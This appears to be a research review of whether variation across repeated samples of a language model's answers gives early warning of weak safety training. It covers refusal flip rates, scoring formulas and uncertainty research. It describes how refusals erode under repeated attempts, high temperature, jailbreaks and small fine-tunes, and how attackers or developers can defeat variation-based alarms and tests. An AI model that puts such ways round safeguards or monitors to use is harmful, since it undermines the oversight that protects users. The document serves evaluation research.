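# Variation under repeated sampling as an early warning of fragile alignment in language models

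## What repeated sampling measures and what fragile alignment means

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and software draws from them at random, so two people who type the same request can get different replies. The replies usually differ only in wording, but the difference can matter a good deal when the request is harmful. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, yet a model may refuse a request in one run and fulfil it in the next. Testers measure this by *repeated sampling*, which means giving the model the same prompt many times and recording every answer.

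The procedure takes few resources and no skill at attacking models. It is less clear whether it also gives early warning. If a model refuses a request most of the time but not always, its safety training may be weak on that request, so that a persistent user, a change of wording or further training would end the refusals altogether. But the request may instead be ambiguous, and the variation harmless.

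### How one prompt draws two answers

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. *Temperature* controls how random each pick is. With $z_v$ as the logit of token $v$ and $T$ as the temperature, the probability of picking $v$ is

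$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the $T=1$ odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. Suppose that at $T=1$ a model gives 99% to a token that opens a refusal and 1% to a token that opens a helpful answer, so the odds are 99 to 1. At $T=0.5$ they become 9,801 to 1. At $T=2$ they shrink to about 10 to 1, and the helpful opening appears in roughly one run in eleven, although the model itself has not changed.

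A pseudo-random number generator makes the picks, starting from a number called the *seed*. Changing only the seed gives a fresh draw from the same probabilities. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) crossed five seeds with four temperatures to get 20 answers per prompt. This covers more conditions than 20 draws at one temperature, but the tally mixes four distributions, so it doesn't estimate a single probability.

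At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), so in principle every run should match. In practice runs differ because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies server load as the main cause, because the number of requests that a server processes together changes the order of the arithmetic. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of numerical precision. At temperature zero Larsen got five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. Rounding can change which token is picked only when the top tokens are almost equally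 likely, so even these differences give some information about near-ties.

Outside testers do not always control these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests and states that the reasoning the model writes before its answer is always on. Testers can still sample such a model repeatedly, but only at the provider's settings.

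### What refusal training changes

A model that has only had its first training on large amounts of text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers therefore add a stage of *safety alignment*, which aims to make the model refuse harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as usually consisting of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) or preference optimisation (training on judgements of which answer is better), with relatively small, targeted adjustments to the model's weights. This training changes probabilities rather than installing a rule, and the formula above gives every token a probability greater than zero at any temperature above zero.

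*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares Llama and Gemma models before and after alignment and reports that their token probabilities differ far more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. Even an unaligned model tends to continue safely if its answer begins with "I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to later tokens staying consistent with those already written. A single unlikely token sampled near the beginning can therefore change whether the whole answer is safe.

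In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at temperature 2, which makes the output much more random. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted in a single sample, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one answer in ten was a coherent non-refusal. About half of the prompts in the full set were requests that a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been improvements.

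In some designs, the critical choice comes after the early tokens, though it is still sampled. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and a decision before it replies, and the effect of its safety training peaks around the decision. Roughly the same probably holds for models that reason at length before replying.

### What goes into the tally

Before variation can be measured, a *judge*, usually another language model, must give each answer a safety label. Larsen's labels are refuse, partly comply and comply. A *flip* is a change of label between two runs of the same prompt, and the *non-refusal rate*, $p$, is the share of answers that are not refusals. In Larsen's data, the twenty answers to one request for copyrighted material included 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so $p$ is 0.9.

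Some flips come from the judge. Larsen looked at 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced five identical texts. For 9 of those prompts, the judge gave the identical texts different labels.

Not every answer that fails to refuse is harmful. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 100 answers to each of 90 prompts at temperature zero. For the model Gemma 3N E4B, 19.5% of the answers either failed to refuse or were harmful, but only 5.4% were labeled harmful. Gemma's failure rate was between 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS 20B, depending on what Broadwater counted as a failure.

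A refusal may not come from the sampled model. On several Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, separate safety classifiers can decline a request before or during the answer. Even repeated refusals from a classifier reveal little about how the model itself would have answered. The programming interface flags these cases, so a tester can separate them from the model's own refusals.

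### Fragile alignment and the ways it fails

According to Liu and colleagues, safe behaviour can rest on mechanisms that work under normal conditions but remain fragile under adversarial inputs, distribution shifts or changes made after training. *Fragile alignment* here means safe behaviour that holds on ordinary test prompts but fails under modest changes or added pressure, so ordinary tests miss the problem. A model that helps with harmful requests whenever asked is badly aligned but not fragile in this sense, because its failures show up in ordinary tests.

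The word covers several failures, and they lie at different distances from what repeated sampling observes.

The form of fragility closest to what repeated sampling measures is failure under repeated attempts, where a user sends the same harmful request until the model complies once. The prompt and model are the same as in the test and only the random sample differs, so the tester has already measured almost the same thing they want to predict.

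A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse, for instance by putting the request in a story. A *perturbation* is a change to the prompt or the serving conditions that should not alter the right answer, such as a harmless rewording. In both cases, the model computes probabilities for a text that the tester never sampled.

*Distribution shift* is a broader term for a difference between the inputs or conditions in a model's testing and those in later use. For example, the later prompts may be longer, in another language or part of an automated task. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

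Further training changes the model itself. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples. The models had complied with almost no harmful requests before this training, but afterwards they gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to compromise safety. According to Liu and colleagues, cruder changes can also compromise it, such as random noise in the weights or *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

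### The hypothesis

Stated exactly, the proposal is this:

An evaluator samples each ordinary prompt many times under fixed settings and measures how much the safety labels vary. Where they vary more, a specified failure is more likely. The failure may be that repeated attempts succeed, that a jailbreak or rewording succeeds, or that behaviour changes under distribution shift or after further training.

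"Ordinary" includes harmful requests if they are plain. Larsen, for example, used the bare requests from two standard test sets and left out the attack strings. This restriction matters because a tester who has already built a jailbreak can count its successes and doesn't need a forecast. "Specified" matters just as much, because evidence that variation predicts the success of repeated attempts only slightly supports the claim that it predicts damage from retraining, which replaces the sampled model with a different one.

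Variation also differs from the non-refusal rate. If a model complies with a harmful prompt in all 20 of 20 samples, the outcome shows no variation, but the model has already failed on that prompt. To be useful, a measure of variation should improve on forecasts based on refusal counts, which an ordinary test already provides.

The hypothesis also takes different forms depending on whether it is about prompts, models or live traffic. The claim about *prompts* is that variation predicts which requests to one model will break first, and the test is to rank requests by variation and then attack them all. The claim about *models* is that variation shows which of several models is weaker. Each model supplies only one data point, however many prompts it answers, so a convincing test needs many models. The claim about *live traffic* is that variation shows whether an incoming input is an attack.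 The operator samples several answers to that input and treats disagreement among them as an alarm. The input may well be a finished jailbreak, so this version drops the restriction to ordinary prompts, and its success depends on how often innocent inputs also produce disagreement.

A pattern across prompts can be reversed across models. Within each of Larsen's four models, prompts with more compliance were less stable. This is partly arithmetic, since both quantities come from the same 20 labels and a prompt with 20 refusals is perfectly stable by definition. Across the models, however, Gemma 3 12B was the most stable and also had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. Four models are far too few to establish a reverse trend, but they do show that a more stable model doesn't necessarily refuse more often. Broadwater also compared models, and its main finding is that models which look broadly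 similar after one to three samples per prompt can differ more under deep sampling. It did not test whether the models with more failures were also easier to jailbreak.

### Two invented prompts

Suppose a tester samples 20 responses to each of two harmful requests, prompt A and prompt B, at the same temperature. The model refuses prompt A 14 times and complies 6 times, and it refuses prompt B all 20 times.

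The tester would like to say that A marks a weak spot. The evidence is already strong that A is weak against repeated attempts. The estimate of $p$ is 0.3, and if the attempts are independent, five of them give at least one non-refusal with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. However, twenty samples leave a wide margin, with a 95% interval for $p$ from about 12% to 54%. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers from a live service may be correlated. The tester should also read the six answers to see whether they contain anything harmful, and ask whether the request had a clear right answer. In Larsen's data, responses wavered most on requests for copyrighted text and least on requests about self-harm. To claim that A would fall to a jailbreak sooner than B, the tester needs results from actual attacks on many requests of both kinds, on the same model.

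The tester can't conclude from 20 refusals in a row that B is safe, because that result is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a non-refusal rate as high as 14%. If the true rate were 1%, 82% of such tests would produce 20 refusals out of 20, yet a user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one non-refusal. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to this wording, this temperature and these weights. The tester would also want to know whether the model or a classifier produced the refusals, and whether other requests that had always been refused were still refused after rewording and after retraining.

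Neither result is enough to rank this model against another. To do that, the tester would have to run the same large set of prompts on several models, with the same judge. If used as an alarm on live traffic, a rule that flags disagreement among sampled answers would stop A, a plain request with no attack in it, and let through a jailbreak that gets a harmful answer every time.

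## Scores of variation and what uncertainty research has shown with them

Once a judge has labelled every answer to a prompt, the evaluator has a tally, such as 6 refusals, 3 partial answers and 1 full answer. There are several ways to reduce this tally to a single score, and most of the scores carry the same information in different units. Those that carry more come largely from research on factual errors, where researchers have tested for several years whether a model that keeps changing its answer is likely to be wrong.

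### Scores computed from the labels

$N$ is the number of answers, and $n_c$ is the number with label $c$. The non-refusal rate, $p$, is 0.4 in this tally (4 of 10 answers). Larsen also reports a "compliance rate", which does not count partial answers as compliance and would be 0.1 here, so published rates are not always comparable.

The *Bernoulli variance* treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin that lands on refusal or non-refusal. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 here and can't exceed 0.25. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rescale it into a score called *outcome consistency*:

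$$(2p-1)^2 = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}$$

They apply the score to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and define $p$ as the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. If $p$ is instead the non-refusal rate, the example scores 0.04, where 1 means that every run ended the same way.

Other scores use all three labels. Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of the commonest label, $\max_c n_c/N$, which is 0.6 in the example. With three labels it cannot fall below a third, and Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if it is under 0.8. *Label entropy* measures how evenly the answers spread over the labels:

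$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ln \frac{n_c}{N}$$

The example gives about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), and the maximum for three labels is 1.10. *Pairwise disagreement* is the share of all pairs of answers whose labels differ:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Ten answers make 45 pairs. The 15 pairs of refusals and the 3 pairs of partial answers match and the other 27 don't, so $D$ is 27/45, or 0.6. This estimates how often two runs of the prompt would give different kinds of answer. The index is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence, since the index rises as answers become more stable and $D$ falls.

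| Refuse / partial / comply | $p$ | Variance | Outcome consistency | Stability index | Entropy (nats) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 / 4 / 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0 / 6 / 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0 / 0 / 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why variance adds nothing to a yes/no outcome

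If the judge uses only two labels, refusal and non-refusal, every score above is a function of $p$. The stability index is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and two fresh runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The variance determines how far $p$ is from one half, but not in which direction. For example, a variance of 0.09 fits both a model that complies once in ten runs and one that complies nine times in ten. Variance is zero both for a model that always complies and for one that always refuses.

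AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, depends only on the order in which the score puts the prompts. Variance rises with $p$, the probability that the model complies, as long as $p$ is below one half. So if the model refuses every prompt in the set more often than not, variance and $p$ produce the same order and the same AUROC. If a test of the early-warning hypothesis shows that variance forecasts jailbreaks on such a set, it shows only that the failure rate forecasts them. Where some prompts have $p$ above one half, variance can do worse, because it gives the same score of zero to requests the model always fulfils and requests it never fulfils.

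The variance computed from the tally is too low on average, by 20% with five answers per prompt and by 5% with twenty. Evaluators should multiply it by $N/(N-1)$ before comparing tests with different numbers of answers per prompt. The formula for pairwise disagreement already includes this correction.

### Scores that carry more than the failure rate

A third label can add information. Larsen's copyright prompt, with 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, has a variance of only 0.09 because the model nearly always gives something. Its stability index is 0.55 because how much the model gives varies. How much this matters for safety depends on what the partial answers contain. Both the index and the entropy ignore the order of the labels, so 6 refusals with 4 partial answers score the same as 6 refusals with 4 full ones.

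For agents, the sequence of actions can vary even when the outcome doesn't. An agent may refuse a task at once in one run, and in another open a file it should have left alone before refusing. Rabanser and colleagues compare runs using two measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. The other measure counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. If one run goes "search, read, send" and another "search, read, delete, send", one insertion turns the first into the second, so the distance is 1/4. Rabanser and colleagues didn't study attacks, so their results don't show whether varied action sequences correlate with weak safety training.

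The model's internal probabilities are a further source. *Token-level entropy* applies the entropy formula to the whole vocabulary at one position in the answer,

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\ln P_t(v),$$

and evaluators usually average it over all positions. It needs only one answer, but it mixes hesitation about wording with hesitation about substance. A model torn between "Sorry" and "I can't" has high entropy at the first token and no doubt about refusing.

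The gap between refusing and complying first tokens addresses this directly. The evaluator lists the tokens that typically open a refusal, $R$, and those that open a compliant answer, $C$, and computes

$$g = \ln \frac{\sum_{v \in R} P_1(v)}{\sum_{v \in C} P_1(v)}.$$

At odds of 99 to 1 in favour of refusing, the gap $g$ is about 4.6. The gap is a one-token estimate of the *refusal margin*, $m$, which is the log-odds of the model refusing a prompt rather than complying. If the first token determines the whole answer, the failure rate is $p = 1/(1+e^g)$, so the gap is again a function of the failure rate. However, the gap can distinguish between low failure rates better than a small sample can. Twenty samples will usually contain no failures whether the true rate is one in a hundred or one in a million, but the gap differs by about 9 between those two rates.

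The gap has two practical limits. In models that reason before they reply, the decision is seldom made at the first token. Many providers also withhold the probabilities needed to calculate the gap. For *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested the five most likely tokens at each position, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 interface returned only one.

Evaluators also have to read token probabilities at the temperature used for sampling. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the small model Qwen 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Sampling at such low entropy would almost never produce such mixed answers. The entropy and the samples probably come from different sampling settings, in which case the zero entropy shows little about how the model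 behaves when sampled.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the best-known score in research on factual errors, groups answers by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect *confabulations*, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed might have produced a different claim. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model names the protein variant KRAS G12C (correct) in some runs and KRAS G12D in others. Comparing the texts word by word doesn't isolate such cases, because a model that knows the answer still phrases it in many ways. The method has three steps.

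1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. An eleventh answer, at temperature 0.1, stands for the model's best attempt, and the aim is to predict whether that answer is right.
2. **Group by mutual entailment.** A second language model judges whether one answer, read together with the question, implies another, and whether the second also implies the first. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
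3. **Compute the entropy.** With $P(C_k)$ as the probability of group $k$, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k P(C_k)\ln P(C_k).$$

A group's probability is the sum of the model's probabilities for the answers in it. A *discrete* version instead uses the group's share of the sampled answers, which requires no access to the model's internals and performed about as well. If seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, the discrete version gives 0.61 nats, however the answers are worded.

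Label entropy uses the same discrete calculation, but the judge's rubric fixes the groups in advance. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning instead. Ten refusals that give different reasons have a label entropy of zero but may have a high semantic entropy, as may ten compliant answers that describe different methods. A high semantic entropy on harmful requests therefore does not necessarily mean that the model refuses in some samples and complies in others.

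The grouping step can also go wrong on ordinary questions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the exact day and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and classified a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

Across 30 pairings of six models with five question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long superseded, so these figures are now historical. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that the method does not address errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

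### Cheaper estimates and an alternative

Sampling ten extra answers for every question takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) replaced the extra answers with a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that predicts whether semantic entropy would be high or low from the model's *hidden states* (the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token). Training the probe requires sampled answers, but no one has to mark them right or wrong. The trained probe needs only a single pass through the model, and it works even on the hidden state just before the first token of the answer.

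To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B background passages that contained the answers. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell. On types of question it had not been trained on, the probe beat probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the model, but it did not perform as well as sampling. These results suggest that a usable estimate of how much a model's refusals vary may be present in the model before it writes anything, although the experiments covered only factual questions.

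Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, kept the sampling and made better use of few samples. If two answers out of two agree, the ordinary formula gives an entropy of zero, which is far too confident. Their Bayesian estimate starts from a prior belief about how probable each meaning is, updates it with the counts, and averages the entropy over everything still plausible. In the basic version, with $K$ possible meanings and a prior weight $\alpha$ on each, the estimate is

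$$E[H] = \psi(K\alpha+N+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha+n_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+n_j+1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. With two labels and $\alpha=1$, two refusals out of two give 0.46 nats, and twenty out of twenty still give 0.17. The number keeps a trace of the failures that a short run of refusals cannot rule out.

The full method also learns how many meanings questions tend to have and uses the probability of each sampled text as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. It draws more samples for prompts where the estimate remains uncertain. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it needed on average 59% as many samples as the original method to match its performance. With two samples per question from Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the full method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the discrete version.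 With five samples, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78.

Neither refinement helps much when every sample has the same wrong meaning. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic Energy* that, in some datasets, nearly half of the questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning were answered wrongly. They instead measure confidence using the logits from which the probabilities are computed. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the logits. They treat a high level as a sign that training covered the topic well. Their measure, called energy, is the average of the negative logits of the chosen tokens over the answers in a group, and low energy means high confidence.

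On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy is always zero, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. Energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but still leaves many confident errors hard to tell from correct answers. The reasoning behind energy is also open to doubt, because the standard training objective depends only on probabilities. Nothing in it directly sets the level of the logits, so any link between that level and knowledge has to arise as a by-product.

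### How well the scores detect errors in current models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small open models on TriviaQA. AUROC for semantic entropy ranged from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is as good as anything in the original work. They then tested whether an operator could keep errors below a chosen rate by letting the model answer only when entropy was low. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy score kept errors to 15% or less unless the model declined almost every question.

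The two results are compatible. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a strict safety target depends on the most confident answers, many of which tie at an entropy of zero and so cannot be separated by any threshold. Refusals have the same problem. If a model refuses most prompts in 20 of 20 samples, the tally cannot rank those prompts against each other, even if it ranks the rest well. Phillips and colleagues did better by adding a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong.

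Pawar and colleagues ran the most demanding recent test, on seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing. The reason was again that the samples agreed with each other. Depending on the dataset, all samples fell into one meaning group for between 39% and 99% of the questions with a fabricated answer.

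Some of that agreement came from the measurement. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, instead of testing for mutual entailment. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit can easily end up in the same group. A variant called Von Neumann entropy uses the same similarities without a cut-off. It raised AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so those answers did vary and the grouping had hidden it. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, the variant reached only 0.55, so grouping alone doesn't explain the failure there. A coarse safety rubric may hide variation in the same way.

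Scores built on token probabilities did better in several of these cases, and classifiers that combined them with semantic scores did best in nearly half of all comparisons across models and datasets. Of the questions with a fabricated answer and only one meaning group, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, also had token uncertainty below the median for sound answers. Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and the leading methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

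| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | five sets, mean | 0.79 | 0.70 (model judges its own answer) |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, ERNIE 21B | two trivia sets | 0.70–0.77 | 0.75–0.81 (energy) |
| Phillips and colleagues | four models, 3B–8B | TriviaQA | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.89 (correctness probe) |
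| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | seven sets | 0.48–0.62 | 0.67–0.81 (best on each set) |

The ranking of methods can change even between similar models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on two 3B models compressed to run on small devices. Semantic entropy came last on Llama 3.2, at 0.69, and first on Qwen 2.5, at 0.89. This is weak evidence that the ranking really reversed, because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, and the interval for the lower figure runs from 0.50 to 0.86. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a score for one model based on results from another.

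Mittal and Mittal also found that all four detectors performed near chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They blame the automatic marking, which marked about 60% of answers correct when models of this size usually get fewer than 30% right. Bad marking can make a useful score look useless, and so can a bad safety judge. But models are likely to repeat the same error on questions that invite misconceptions, so the detectors might have struggled even with perfect marking.

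*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors that used the model's internal states outperformed those that sampled answers, but they needed labelled training examples in the language concerned and did poorly when trained on English alone. Sampling doesn't need labelled examples, which is a large part of its appeal for early warning.

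In long answers, uncertainty falls after the first false claim. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy for individual false claims in the output of four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. For refusals, this favours comparing complete answers sampled from the start, as repeated sampling does, over measuring uncertainty late in an answer that has already begun to comply.

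### The assumption that consistent answers are correct

All of these methods rely on consistent answers being more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that they could test:

- *Sim-Correct*: a correct answer resembles the other correct answers to the same question more than an incorrect answer does.
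- *Sim-Separate*: correct answers resemble one another more than incorrect answers resemble one another.
- *Sim-Any*: a correct answer resembles all the other answers, right or wrong, more than an incorrect answer does.

Only Sim-Any is of direct practical use, because it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which answers are correct.

Xiao and colleagues collected 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured similarity mainly by the share of words that two answers have in common. Their eight datasets covered question answering, summarisation and translating plain requests into database queries. For each dataset, they compared the average similarity of correct and incorrect answers, first over the whole dataset and then, with significance tests, over random groups of questions. All three statements held on average in all eight datasets. As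 a confidence score, an answer's average similarity to the others had an AUROC of 0.85 on conversational questions, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on database queries, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for the model's average token probability.

The support is broad, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. In question answering and summarisation, Xiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the similarity score and the judgement of correctness it is meant to predict both depend on word overlap. The database results avoid this problem, because Xiao and colleagues ran each query and checked what it returned, but those results have the lowest AUROC of the three tasks. The significance tests also treat pairs of answers to the same question as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

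The hypothesis held less well for a model fine-tuned on the database task than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied. If safety training has a similar effect, the cases where it fails may also show little variation, although nobody in this work tested that.

The majority answer to a factual question is a reasonable guess at the truth, but the majority response to a harmful request may be compliance. If a model complies nine times out of ten, Sim-Any would mark the single refusal as the probable mistake. Consistency can show how settled a model's behaviour is, but the evaluator has to decide separately whether that behaviour is safe.

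### Two kinds of uncertainty in one set of answers

A model's answers can vary between runs because a question has several acceptable answers. A model asked to name a French city may output Lyon in one run and Lille in the next, and both are correct. This *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or the data. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and more knowledge would remove it. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B repeatedly what a certain protein does and got a different function each time.

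A standard way to separate the two is to imagine many models that fit the same training data about equally well. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of one such model, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$H\big[E_\theta P(y \mid x,\theta)\big] = E_\theta H\big[P(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average spread of answers within a single model, and the second is how much the models disagree. Researchers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Repeated sampling uses one set of weights, so it estimates the spread within one model but does not measure the disagreement between models.

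Ma and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. That is correct by definition, but in practice a model that lacks knowledge often spreads its probability over several guesses, and semantic entropy measures that spread within the single model too. Otherwise it could not detect confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues, and later Ciosek and colleagues, do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Variation in one model's answers reflects both true ambiguity and the ignorance that leads the model to guess, but not the ignorance that makes it repeat the same mistake every time.

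Attempts to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty using one model's answers have had little success so far. Pawar and colleagues tested a score that extracts an epistemic component from the similarities among the samples. On GPT-5.4 its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.63, nearly the same as that of plain semantic entropy.

The distinction matters for the early-warning hypothesis because only one kind of variation suggests weak safety training. Reasonable people disagree about whether a model should quote a few lines of a song, so inconsistent responses to such a request may reflect that disagreement. Inconsistent responses to a clearly dangerous request in an unusual phrasing are more worrying, since the right answer is plain and the model has apparently not learned it firmly. Because the two prompts can produce identical tallies, evaluators could partly separate them by asking several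 people how the model should respond to each prompt and giving less weight to variation where those people disagree.

### An earlier attempt with images

Researchers tried using uncertainty to detect attacks before language models were in wide use. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman and colleagues ran each picture through a classifier many times with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. They used the variation among the outputs, together with a measure of how unusual the picture was, to flag altered images. The method worked well against the attacks of the time.

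Later that year Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated this detector and nine others. Their attacks already searched for pixel changes by optimising an objective, so they added the detector to that objective to find changes that fooled the classifier without triggering the detector. The dropout score was the hardest of the ten to beat and required larger changes to the images.

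Attackers can also adapt to an operator who uses semantic entropy to flag jailbreaks, so a convincing test needs attackers who know about the alarm and try to keep the model's answers consistent. Forecasting from plain prompts is less exposed to this problem because the evaluator picks the prompts and no attacker can tune them. However, a developer could still train a model to answer the usual test prompts consistently, which would remove the variation from the test even if the model were no harder to break.

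## How often refusals flip and how many samples are needed to see it

Larsen's study, last revised in October 2026, provides the most direct count of refusal flips. Larsen gave 876 plain harmful requests, 491 from the AdvBench test set and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them all.

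Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received at least two different labels across 20 answers. Only 6.7% to 12.0% were seriously unstable, meaning that the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers.

| Share of prompts that flip | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
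| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Flips became more common at higher temperatures, though for Qwen 3 the increase stopped early. Most prompts were hardly affected, and the mean stability index fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, so more flipping didn't mean more compliance. Larsen suspects that very random sampling produces less coherent answers, which the judge doesn't count as help.

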